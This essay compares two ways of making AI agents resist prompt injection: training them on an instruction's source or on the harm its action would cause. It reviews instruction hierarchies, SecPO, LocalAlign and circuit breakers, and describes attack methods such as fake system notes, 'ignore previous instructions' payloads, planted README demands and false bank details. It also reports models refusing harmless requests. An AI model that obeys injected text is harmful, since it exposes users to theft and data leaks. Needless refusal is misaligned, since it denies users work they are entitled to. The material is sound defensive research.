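# Should safety training for AI agents depend on where an instruction came from or on what harm would follow?

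## How outside text steers an agent, and what a defence can check

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools that read from and act on the outside world. Agents now handle email, browse the web and write software for their users. These tasks require them to read text written by strangers, who can write it to steer the agent. An email might contain a hidden order to forward the whole inbox to someone else. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of such attacks, that the software-security foundation OWASP has ranked prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models in every edition of its list since 2023. In one known case, EchoLeak, attackers could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything.

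A provenance-based defence checks where the instruction or data behind an action came from. A consequence-based defence checks what effect the action would have, whatever prompted it. The two often give the same result. If a stranger's email tells an agent to pay that stranger, both would block the payment, because the instruction came from the wrong source and the payment would do harm. The choice between the defences matters only when they give different results, and knowing how outside text reaches the agent helps to identify those cases.

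### The agent loop and its single stream of text

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software around the model assembles a prompt from the list of available tools, standing instructions, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, integers that stand for fragments of text, and generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer to the user or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model gives its final answer.

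Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. So if the third tool call fetches a hostile web page, the text of that page stays in the prompt at every later step, at least until the software condenses the conversation to save space.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep command and data apart so that the database engine never runs the data as a command. Current language models have no equivalent. They predict the next token from all the tokens so far, and the user's request and the attacker's text are the same kind of tokens, as teaching slides from UT Austin point out. In David C's example, a recruiter's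 tool sends a model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV itself. A candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it may well get an interview. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

Developers instead rely on labels. The software gives each item in the prompt a message role, and Bolin lists four in decreasing order of weight: system, developer, user and assistant. Used this way, a role is a trust label, a mark of how far the model should trust a piece of its input. A rule that ranks instructions by role is an instruction hierarchy. But the labels are in the same stream as the text they label. In harmony, the format that OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models, special tokens mark the start of each message and its role, and the model has to learn from training what those tokens should mean.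 The model therefore has only a learned tendency to respect a boundary, unlike a database engine, which enforces its boundary in code.

The labels also only loosely reflect who wrote the words. An entry point is any route by which text or data reaches the model, such as a user message, a web page, a file, a tool description or a stored memory. Damianakis and Psounis summarise how several vendors rank these routes. Web pages, tool outputs, uploaded files, automatically saved memories and messages from other agents are at the bottom, with no authority. Text quoted inside a user's message belongs there too, but a user who pastes an email into the chat sends a stranger's words under the user's own label. Tool descriptions rank high if they are the developer's own, but at the bottom if they arrive from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools.

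Sources are in the bottom tier more because they have no right to instruct the agent than because they are unreliable. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) argues that a web page's author may decide what the page contains, and a tool provider may return data, but neither role gives them authority to redefine the user's task. This applies to honest websites as well as dishonest ones.

In a prompt injection, a third party places text where the agent will read it, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do something it was trained to refuse. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, treat these as fundamentally different problems, though some methods of attack and defence carry over. Damianakis and Psounis use the term "injection" more broadly,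 to include cases where a user overrides an application's rules, for example by making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor. Sorting attacks by who the attacker is helps here because a prompt injection has an untrusted source that a defence could in principle detect, while a jailbreak has none.

### Four invoices

Suppose a user gives an agent access to an inbox and a bank account and tells it to pay this month's invoices. That instruction creates a grant, the authority the user has given the agent for a task. Here the grant covers paying suppliers the user owes. It helps that this grant is fairly narrow. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns that hidden text can more easily mislead a model that has a very broad instruction, such as to review the user's emails and take whatever action they need.

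In case A, an email in the inbox contains an instruction to pay a stranger. In case B, an email that looks like a supplier's invoice gives false bank details but contains no instruction. The agent was already going to pay that supplier, and the false details send the money to a thief. In case C, the user, rather than an outsider, asks for a fraudulent payment, perhaps to settle an invented invoice from an employer's account. In case D, a genuine supplier emails to ask the payer to quote an order number with the transfer.

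| | Harmful effect | Harmless effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrusted source** | A: an email orders a payment to a stranger. B: an email supplies false bank details | D: a supplier's email asks for an order number |
| **Trusted source** | C: the user asks for a fraudulent payment | The ordinary request to pay what the user owes |

Under a pure source rule, the agent follows the user's instructions and ignores everyone else's. This handles case A correctly. It fails in C because the user is the trusted source and the rule includes no further check. It also fails in D, where the request for the order number comes from an outsider. The agent ignores it, and the supplier receives a payment it may not be able to match to an order. In B, there is nothing for the rule to reject, because the only instruction is the user's own. *AgentSys* (2026) calls this data-flow manipulation, in which planted text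 corrupts the data the agent uses to fill in a tool call, such as the account number in a transfer.

A stricter source rule could bar outside data from influencing any payment. That would stop B but also every honest invoice, since real bank details and amounts arrive by email too. Inspecting the email more closely may not help much either. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the more developed attacks resemble social engineering, so detecting a malicious input amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

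A pure harm rule blocks any action that would do damage and allows the rest, no matter who asked. It gets D right. It also gets A right if it counts an unexplained payment to a stranger as harm, and C right if the fraud is visible in the request. It has trouble with B, because a payment of the expected amount to an expected supplier looks like exactly what the user wanted, and the only thing wrong is the account number. The rule would catch this if the agent had perfect knowledge. Given only what the agent can see, the rule would need something more, such as a comparison with the account the user paid last month, which is already a check on the number's provenance.

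The source rule gets one case in four right, and the harm rule perhaps three. That score shouldn't carry much weight, since the cases were chosen to make the rules disagree and aren't a representative sample. The harm rule also has a gap that the table doesn't show. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 100 test scenarios in which the attacker's goal is a harmless but irrelevant tool call. In their example, the result of booking a tutoring session contains text that makes the agent log someone's blood pressure. A pure harm rule would allow this. They count it as a failure, partly because an agent should not call random tools and partly because harmless steps can add up to an attack. A ransomware attack, for example, can consist of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, each of which is a routine task.

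The blood-pressure entry and the order number in case D differ in whether the request serves the user's task. Neither the source of a request nor the harm it would cause shows this directly.

In practice, developers combine the two rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source in a chain of command. Case C shows why such a ranking is not enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard rules that no user or developer can override, including rules against contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm and against breaking the law. It also describes guidance on side effects, which favours reversible actions and actions proportionate to the goal.

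### What the check looks at, and where it runs

These defences differ in two ways that discussions often conflate. The first is whether the defence checks the source of an instruction or the effect of following it. The second is where the check is enforced. A developer can train it into the model as a learned tendency, or build it into software around the model that acts on whatever the model outputs. The two choices are independent, and all four combinations exist.

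Training a model to respect an instruction hierarchy teaches the model itself to take account of where an instruction came from. Source-based limits can also be enforced outside the model. David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that opens a stranger's email loses access to the user's bank account, regardless of the email's wording.

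A defence can likewise check effects from inside the model or from outside it. A model that refuses to make a fraudulent payment is applying a harm signal it learned in training. An action gate, which checks the agent's proposed action before it is executed, applies one from outside. OpenAI's Safe Url is an action gate that detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI thinks of attacks as needing both a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. On that view, a defender can stop an attack by cutting off either one.

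Keeping the questions apart matters most when a defence fails. If an agent with source training pays the thief in case B, the defence checked the wrong signal. More training on that signal would not help, so the defence needs a different rule. If the same agent obeys the email in case A, the signal was adequate, since the order plainly came from outside, but the training failed to make the agent act on it. The defence then needs a better way to enforce the rule it already has.

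### Measuring attacks and usefulness

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. Kurakin and colleagues report its complement, the share of scenarios in which the agent resists. Either number means little unless the reader also knows who attacked and how many times.

A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the approach in response to the defence. According to Kurakin and colleagues, frontier models had largely solved the static tests by mid-2025, but adaptive attacks later that year raised success rates against twelve published defences from nearly 0% to over 90%. Their own results depended heavily on the attacker's skill. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when weaker Gemini models had 150 queries to break it. When Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, resistance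 fell to 87%, and to 66% with the full budget of up to 320 queries. Google had switched off the protections around the model, so these figures measure only the resistance it learned in training.

Even an attack that rarely works is likely to succeed if it is tried often enough. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, that chance is 9.6% for ten attempts, 63% for a hundred, and 99.97% for 800. A success rate "at 800" is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 800 attempts works. An attacker can also spread the attempts across victims, for example by sending the same email to 800 people.

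But real attempts are not fully independent. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, models each harmful query as having its own success probability. An average success rate of 1% could mean that attacks succeed 1% of the time in every scenario. It could also mean that they always succeed in one scenario in a hundred and never in the rest, in which case 800 attempts at the same scenario are no more likely to succeed than one. If attempts do not improve with repetition, applying the formula to the average rate therefore gives an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success.

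Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a test in which an attack tool that the security firm Gray Swan had refined on earlier models got 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no outside safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios. The actual number was 13, which is still about a third of the scenarios. By contrast, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that attempts on a small open model were close to independent. Its best family of attacks worked about half the time. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 99.9% chance of at least one success, and resending one prompt ten times still succeeded at least once in 93.6% of cases.

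An adaptive attacker makes the formula wrong in the other direction, because p rises as the attacker learns. Anthropic cautions that its test favours attackers here, because real attackers seldom know the target system in detail and are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly.

These numbers don't measure how well the agent does its job. An agent that refuses to pay anyone has an attack success rate of zero, so a fair test also has to report usefulness, the share of ordinary, permitted tasks that the agent still completes. Anthropic reports both refusals and usefulness for requests that come from the user (case C). Its smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, refused 92.4% of malicious coding requests, compared with 89.0% for Claude Opus 5, but it also failed on about one in twelve of the permitted requests in the same test. Opus 5 helped with 99.8% of the permitted requests, which included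 some sensitive ones, such as scanning a network.

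## The case for training on where an instruction came from

The attacker's goal in a prompt injection can be almost anything. *LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with jailbreaks, which typically aim at a limited family of outputs that safety policies forbid. A prompt injection only has to replace the user's task with a different one. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to recommend the most suitable product, and a line planted in the product data makes it answer "Product 3" instead of "Product 1". No list of dangerous actions would include recommending a product, but the planted line may lead the user to buy the wrong one.

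The same action can also be harmless or harmful depending on who asked for it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an email assistant that opens a message from Bob. In it, Bob suggests a meeting at 10am, then tells the assistant to forward every email in the inbox to his address. Forwarding the emails would be ordinary work if the owner of the inbox had asked for it, but it is theft when the request comes from Bob.

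A rule about sources avoids both problems, because the agent only needs to know that the order came from an email and that people who send emails have no authority to direct it. It doesn't need a list of harms or a prediction of what Bob will do with the emails. The hard part is getting a model to follow the rule when the trust label and the attack are both just text in the same stream.

### The 2024 instruction hierarchy

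Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared language models to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems solved that problem decades ago by giving programs different levels of privilege. They proposed similar levels for the instructions a model receives, with system messages above user messages and tool outputs at the bottom.

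Under their hierarchy, the model should still follow some lower-ranked instructions. If a developer sets up a car-sales bot and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should do so, because the request fits the developer's purpose. The team called such instructions aligned. An instruction is misaligned if it contradicts the ones above it or has nothing to do with them, as when a user asks the car-sales bot to explain the Navier-Stokes equations.

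To teach the model to follow aligned instructions, the team split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they used a method they called context ignorance, which trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. A second model, rewarded whenever it confused the first, wrote the injections for the web-browsing examples.

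Wallace and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported that robustness improved by up to 63%. They deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, along with injections through any tool except browsing. Robustness to these attacks still improved by up to 34%, which they took as a sign that the model had learned the hierarchy itself. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks, and they expected that powerful attacks would still work.

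Simple attacks have worked against GPT-4o mini, a model into which OpenAI built the instruction hierarchy. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested it with an attack that anyone could type. The planted text pretends that the user's task is finished, tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, and then sets a new task. The paper scores how well the model did the attacker's task on a scale from 0 to 1. This is not quite an attack success rate, because some tasks, such as summarising, earn partial credit. The model did the attacker's tasks about as well as it did the same kinds of task when it received them directly. On a set of seven language tasks, it scored 0.68 under attack and 0.71 when asked directly. On multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 0.75 under attack and 0.73 when asked directly.

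The test may have been a harder test of the instruction hierarchy than it appears. Jia and colleagues describe each input as one string containing the user's instruction, the data and the injection, in that order. If a developer sends that string as a single user message, no label marks the data as less trusted. Wallace and colleagues had advised developers to put the task and the outside text in separate messages for this reason. But they also described the single string as the typical format, so a defence that fails on it would fail in many real applications.

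### IH-Challenge and graders written in code

OpenAI researchers returned to the problem in March 2026 with *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which describes several ways that training on a hierarchy can go wrong. A model may fail a test because the task was too hard, even though it ranked the instructions correctly. If another language model does the grading, the model in training may learn to fool the grader. It may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up.

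They start with a precise rule for combining instructions. Take the set of all possible responses, then go through the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. Each role's instructions permit some set of responses. If that set overlaps with what is left so far, keep only the overlap. If there is no overlap, ignore that role's instructions and move on. In symbols, with Bᵢ for the responses left after role i and Cᵢ for the responses that role i permits:

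Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, a structured data format, and the user wants the answer in Spanish. The model should write JSON containing Spanish text. If the model then reads a web page with an instruction to write plain prose and no JSON, it can't follow both that instruction and the system message, and it should ignore the web page's instruction.

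This rule handles case D better than the pure source rule did, because the agent can pay the supplier and quote the order number as the supplier asked. Taken literally, though, it fails to block the attack in case A. An agent can pay every invoice and also pay the stranger, so the attacker's order is compatible with the user's instruction unless a higher-priority instruction rules out other payments. The 2024 hierarchy avoided this problem by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned. Guo and colleagues' formula does not exclude the payment to the stranger, but they surely do not want the agent to make it, since they call tool messages untrusted and want the model to ignore injected orders in its agent tests.

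Each training task consists of a high-ranked instruction, a gap for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that grades the response. The instructions are easy to follow, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. The program checks only whether the response followed the high-ranked instruction, so it works whatever an attacker writes in the gap. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out because no program could grade them objectively. This also favours training on sources, because code can often check whether a response obeyed the system message, while deciding whether a response was harmful usually takes judgement.

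During training, a second model without safety guardrails fills the gap. It proposes a message, receives the current trained model's response and its grade, and revises the message until its budget runs out. The attacker never changes, but its attacks get harder because the model it has to beat keeps improving. Other tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message has declared not confidential, and refusing these counts as a failure. When the researchers removed these tasks, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

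The full training raised the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the model, offering bounties for success and letting them revise their attacks as they went. Robustness against these attackers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (about 52, compared with 33). They attacked the same types of task used in training, so this is evidence of robustness to new attacks but not on new types of task. On a fixed internal set of prompt injections against agents, the score rose from 44% to 100%. However, when the researchers trained another model specifically to beat the finished defence, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily.

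The model's score for matching users' style preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40, and the share of conversations in which graders preferred it to o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. Scores in science and mathematics hardly changed.

The training also made the model better at following a safety policy in the system message, and unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. So a model trained on rank can refuse the fraudulent payment in case C if the developer has written a rule against fraud. But the developer then has to list the harms, which the source rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

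### Training a preference for the user's answer

Another line of research uses just two levels, a trusted prompt and untrusted data. Gong and colleagues describe how its methods developed. StruQ puts the prompt and the data in separate fields, marks the fields with reserved tokens, and strips those tokens from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them. It then trains the model on clean and injected inputs, always with the correct answer as the target. SecAlign also shows the model the answer the attacker wants, and trains it to prefer the correct one. Meta-SecAlign varies where the injection appears, so that the model cannot simply learn to distrust the end of the data. It also has the model write both answers itself, which harms its general abilities less.

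Jia and colleagues re-tested the first two of these methods on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Both mostly resisted the simple attack that had worked on GPT-4o mini, which scored between 0.03 and 0.14 against them. They did much worse against GCG, an attack that uses the model's weights to search for token strings that make the attacker's answer more likely. GCG scored at least 0.80 against StruQ on both benchmarks, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. Those figures come from only 50 and 25 examples, and an attacker needs access to the weights to run GCG. The defences also reduced the model's performance more than their developers had reported. Its score on the seven language tasks fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. The original evaluations missed much of this because they relied mainly on one injected command, to print the word "Hacked!".

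Gong and colleagues blame the training examples. In their illustration, the user asks whether the forecast is for a sunny day, and the correct answer is "True". The injected command asks for a multiplication, and its answer is "98". A model can learn to reject "98" because it is obviously out of place, without learning much about who asked for it. Their method, LocalAlign, instead uses near misses, such as an injected command that asks whether the forecast suggests rain. The answer to that command, "False", is wrong but looks like an answer to the user's question.

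LocalAlign starts from a model already trained with Meta-SecAlign. The model writes near misses, which are new commands of the same general kind as the user's, about the same data, but with different answers. Training then gives more weight to the examples in which the model's preference for the correct answer is weakest. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the success rate of simple attacks from 45% to 7% on questions about scientific papers, and from 13.5% to zero on a test of agents that use tools. Removing only the near misses raised the rate on the agent test to 21.5%, so they seem to account for most of the improvement there. The method is weaker when the model has to combine several documents, where attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded 23% of the time.

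Gong and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as small, and on most of their tests it was. But Llama's instruction-following score fell from 80.3% before any defence to 73.9%, and Qwen3 4B's score on a hard knowledge test fell from 56.7% to 49.4%. Meta-SecAlign alone had already lowered these scores to 75.2% and 50.2%.

### SecPO and the answer to the clean input

Near misses make the training examples harder but leave the training objective largely unchanged. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SecPO* that the objective itself limits the model.

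Each training example has a clean input, the same input with an injected command added, a good answer and a bad answer. The good answer is the one that the original, undefended model gives to the clean input. The bad answer is the one it gives when it receives the injected command by itself. For any model and any input, let L be the log-probability of the good answer minus the log-probability of the bad one. If L is positive, the model favours the good answer. Meta-SecAlign minimises

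loss = −log σ(β × [L_new(injected) − L_old(injected)])

where "new" is the model in training, "old" is the undefended model, β is a constant (0.1 in these experiments), and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the loss from direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a standard method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers. It rewards the new model for favouring the good answer more strongly than the old model did on the same input.

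Under certain conditions, minimising this loss amounts to maximising a reward for good answers minus a penalty for drifting from the old model. The penalty is meant to keep the model from losing its other abilities. But it compares the two models on injected inputs, where the old model follows the attacker's instructions, so it pulls the new model back towards the behaviour the training is supposed to remove.

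Chen and colleagues ask what an ideal model would do instead. It would meet two requirements:

- It answers an injected input as if the injection were not there: ideal(injected) = ideal(clean).
- It answers a clean input as the old model does: ideal(clean) = old(clean).

Together these give ideal(injected) = old(clean). Nobody has the ideal model, but the developer can find out how it would respond to an injected input by running the old model on the clean version. The developer has that version because they made each injected training input from a clean one. This is close to the context ignorance of 2024, which also used the answer to the clean input as its target, except that the clean input now also sets the point from which the model should not drift.

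The new loss follows in three steps. First, replace the old model in the penalty with the ideal one, and write q(y) for the probability that the old model gives to answer y on the clean input. The model that best balances reward r(y) against the penalty then gives each answer a probability proportional to q(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Second, solve this for the reward, which gives r(y) = β × log(new(y)/q(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Third, assume that the chance of the good answer beating the bad one is σ of the difference between their rewards, a common assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model. The constant cancels in the difference, and the negative logarithm of that chance is the SecPO loss:

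loss = −log σ(β × [L_new(injected) − L_old(clean)])

Only the last term has changed, from "injected" to "clean". Suppose, with invented numbers, that L for the old model is −50 with the injection and +50 without it. Partway through training, the new model reaches L = 0 on the injected input, so it is equally likely to obey the user or the attacker. The strength of the training signal is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the quantity inside σ in the loss. Under DPO, m is 0.1 × (0 + 50) = 5, so the signal is below 1% of its maximum and training has nearly stopped at this point. Under SecPO, m is 0.1 × (0 − 50) = −5, so the signal is still at 99% of its maximum.

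The actual training runs show a similar effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO pushed the average log-probability of the bad answers down to about −400, and SecPO pushed it down to about −700. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation does not show that their training pairs satisfy the Bradley-Terry assumption, so while it is a good reason to try the loss, the case for using it depends on the experiments.

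### Training on stronger attacks

Chen and colleagues also fault Meta-SecAlign for training only on simple, fixed attacks. They instead use adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model as it learns and trains it on the attacks that work best. Gong and colleagues had estimated that adversarial training with GCG would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, compared with about five for their ordinary training. Chen and colleagues used one commercial language model to write the attacks and another to score them. For each example, the attacker made 240 attempts, eight in each of 30 rounds, and training used the best one. The run took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, and also incurred fees for the two commercial models.

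The training data consists of 19,157 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, with no examples of agents at work. In one pair, the user asks for a program that finds the prime numbers in a range, which is given in the data as 4 to 20. The injected text repeats the user's request and adds a fake system note that the response must end with an anagram of "fire" to pass a validation check. The researchers generated these attacks against Llama 3.1 8B and reused them to train a larger open model, Qwen3.6-27B.

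They tested with three adaptive attacks that were not used in training. Two of them, a genetic search and a tree search, are fairly similar to the training attack because they also have a language model write and refine the injections. The third, PISmith, is less similar. It trains a dedicated attacker by reinforcement learning and then gives it only ten attempts per example. The table shows attack success rates for the Qwen model, with simple instruction-following tasks in the first three rows and agents in the rest.

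| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, at 800 | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Tree search, at 800 | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| PISmith, at 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, genetic search, at 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| DTaP, injections that resemble the task | 58.8% | 55.1% | 12.3% |

AgentDojo gives an agent jobs in simulated workplaces, such as handling messages and booking travel. The adaptive attack used on it comes from "The Attacker Moves Second", the 2025 study that broke twelve published defences. Meta-SecAlign hardly helps against this attack, while SecPO stops most attempts. The attack succeeded against SecPO on seven of 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, or 8.8%, and with so few pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6% to 17.2%. On the same test, the attack succeeded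 11.3% of the time against GPT-5.5, a far larger OpenAI model. DTaP is much bigger, with 1,838 scenarios in areas such as medicine, finance and customer service, but its attacks do not adapt to the defence.

SecPO's figures in the table reflect both the new loss and the stronger training attacks. On the simple tasks, Chen and colleagues measured the two separately. Both lowered the success rate, and which one lowered it more depended on the attack used in the test. With the genetic search against the Qwen model, stronger training attacks alone reduced the rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new loss then reduced it to 13.3%. With PISmith, stronger training attacks reduced it from 94.0% to 6.5%, and the new loss then reduced it to 1.8%. They did not report the same breakdown for the adaptive AgentDojo test or for DTaP.

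The last row of the table bears most directly on the argument about sources. In 481 of the DTaP scenarios, the injection concerns the same thing as the user's task. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a patient, and the injected text asks for a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The agent with Meta-SecAlign gave a wrong diagnosis, while the agent with SecPO gave the correct one, internal haemorrhoids. A defence that looked for off-topic text would miss this injection. A check on the action alone would have to repeat the diagnosis to discover the harm, because the wrong answer is believable. The request can be recognised as an attack by its source. These scenarios are still harder to defend against than the others, with an attack success rate of 12.3% compared with about 6% for the rest of DTaP.

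The training also carried over to images, which surprised the researchers because it had used only text. They tested an attack called Repeat-After-Me, which writes instructions on top of an image and keeps revising them. They used it to try to make the model leak private information, make harmful tool calls and take harmful actions in an agent built with the OpenClaw software. With 1,600 attempts, the attack never succeeded against SecPO, but it succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. After SecPO training, the model's accuracy on ordinary questions about images was 95.2%, compared with 96.0% before. The result is striking, but a single attack method is weak evidence about new entry points in general.

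### Attacks that still succeed

Chen and colleagues examined the seven attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo and the 140 that succeeded on DTaP. Many of them present the attacker's request as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, the user asks the agent to repair a Python installation. According to a README file in the project, the agent must also write and run a small program that uses MD5, an outdated and insecure way of hashing data, for the tests to pass. The agent makes the repair and writes the program. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might well not notice anything wrong.

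These attacks exploit the same gap in the compatibility rule as the stranger's payment, because they ask for something extra that the agent can do without disobeying the user. The simplest response is to ignore every instruction in untrusted text, which is the goal of SecPO's training data. An agent that did this consistently would reject the README's demand, but in case D it would also ignore the supplier's harmless request. Chen and colleagues say that following an outside instruction only when it is consistent with the user's request remains an open problem. They also warn against treating an instruction as authorised just because it seems relevant.

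The defence does at least make attacks more expensive. A successful attack on AgentDojo cost the attacker an average of $34.90 against SecPO and $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign. Neither amount would do much to deter an attacker who hopes to empty a bank account.

Other attacks contain no instruction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a false bug report that leads an agent to conclude, by itself, that it should download the attacker's software. Case B, with its false bank details, works the same way. Gong and colleagues tested this kind of attack by planting false information in documents that a model used to answer questions. The attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time against the undefended model, 57.6% against Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% against LocalAlign. Training a model to ignore commands in the data gives it little protection against false information.

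All of SecPO's results also depend on someone telling the agent which parts of its input to trust, an assumption Chen and colleagues state. They think the distinction is clear in most real cases. They count a user's command or an email from someone the user knows as trusted, and a random email or a copied paragraph as untrusted. But text that a user pastes into a message gets the same label as the user's own words, and an email from a friend's account may not be trustworthy if the account isn't secure.

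The labels in the tests were correct, and sometimes more precise than a real agent could expect. In the diagnosis example, the attacker added the harmful sentence to the end of a tool's description, and the test labeled that sentence untrusted. Software in a real deployment would have to work out where the genuine description ended and the attacker's text began, or distrust the whole description. The 7.6% on DTaP shows how well the model uses correct labels when it has them.

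## The case for training on what harm an action would do

A defence based on an action's effects doesn't need most trust labels. As long as the agent can tell that its next action would do damage, nobody has to separate a tool's genuine description from an attacker's text.

A defence based on harm may also have less to cover. Every product an agent connects to gives attackers new places to leave text, such as calendar entries, chat messages, plug-ins and saved memories. The effects most users want to prevent make a shorter list: the agent sends their money away, discloses their data or destroys their files. To do any of these, it has to call a tool, usually one the developer installed and understands. If training makes the agent careful with the payment tool, that care should apply to every route that ends in a payment, including routes nobody has thought of yet.

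*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that classifies each of its 496 test tasks separately by entry, meaning how the unsafe influence arises or reaches the agent, and by impact, meaning the damage that results. The same impact can follow from several entries. For example, a hidden instruction in a web page, a poisoned plug-in and a malicious user can each get an agent to damage local files. One entry can also lead to several impacts, since a hidden instruction might be meant to leak data, corrupt the agent's memory or make a payment.

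Li and colleagues list five entry points and seven impacts, but both numbers depend on how finely they divided things up, so the counts don't establish that there are fewer harms than entry points. Their entry for untrusted external content alone covers seven kinds of carrier, from files to bank records. The case for training on harm is stronger if it rests on control, because an attacker can find a new entry point without the developer's help but usually can't give the agent a new tool. This argument is weaker for an agent that can run any command in a terminal, because that single tool can delete files, send data or open a connection to an attacker's server. Some effects also become entry points later. An agent that saves a false rule to its memory may have done no visible damage yet, but the rule can steer it in a later session, which is why Li and colleagues put memory contamination on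 both lists.

The benchmark also includes 101 tasks that involve no outsider. In 46 of them, the user makes the unsafe request. In the other 55, there is no attacker, and the agent does damage by guessing what a vague or urgent request meant. A rule based only on an instruction's source would reject none of these requests.

### Refusal training

Developers have mostly taught models about harm by training them to refuse unsafe requests. They sort requests into safe and unsafe, then train the model on examples of good replies. Next, they use reinforcement learning on more requests, rewarding the model for refusing the unsafe ones and answering the rest.

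Refusal training is only partly a consequence-based defence, because the model learns to judge the request rather than the effects of its answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two questions to o3, an OpenAI model that had refusal training. Both asked for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one, although a full answer to either would have been equally useful to someone planning an attack.

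Refusal training also works much better on some models than on others. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, sent plainly harmful requests to two small open models. Llama 3 8B complied with 12.4% of them and Mistral 7B with 57.8%. Both complied far more often when the tester wrote the first words of the reply, because a model that has started a harmful answer tends to continue.

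### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues wanted a defence that would still work after a model had started a harmful answer. As a model writes, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a representation. They reasoned that a harmful answer depends on certain representations, whatever prompt led to it. As in the earlier argument about entries and harms, a developer who disrupts those representations would not need to foresee every prompt.

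The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, so that the model's habit of refusing does not get in the way. The other contains ordinary conversations, which the model should handle as before. At each step, the method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(original, new)), on harmful text

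retain loss = ‖original − new‖, on ordinary text

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

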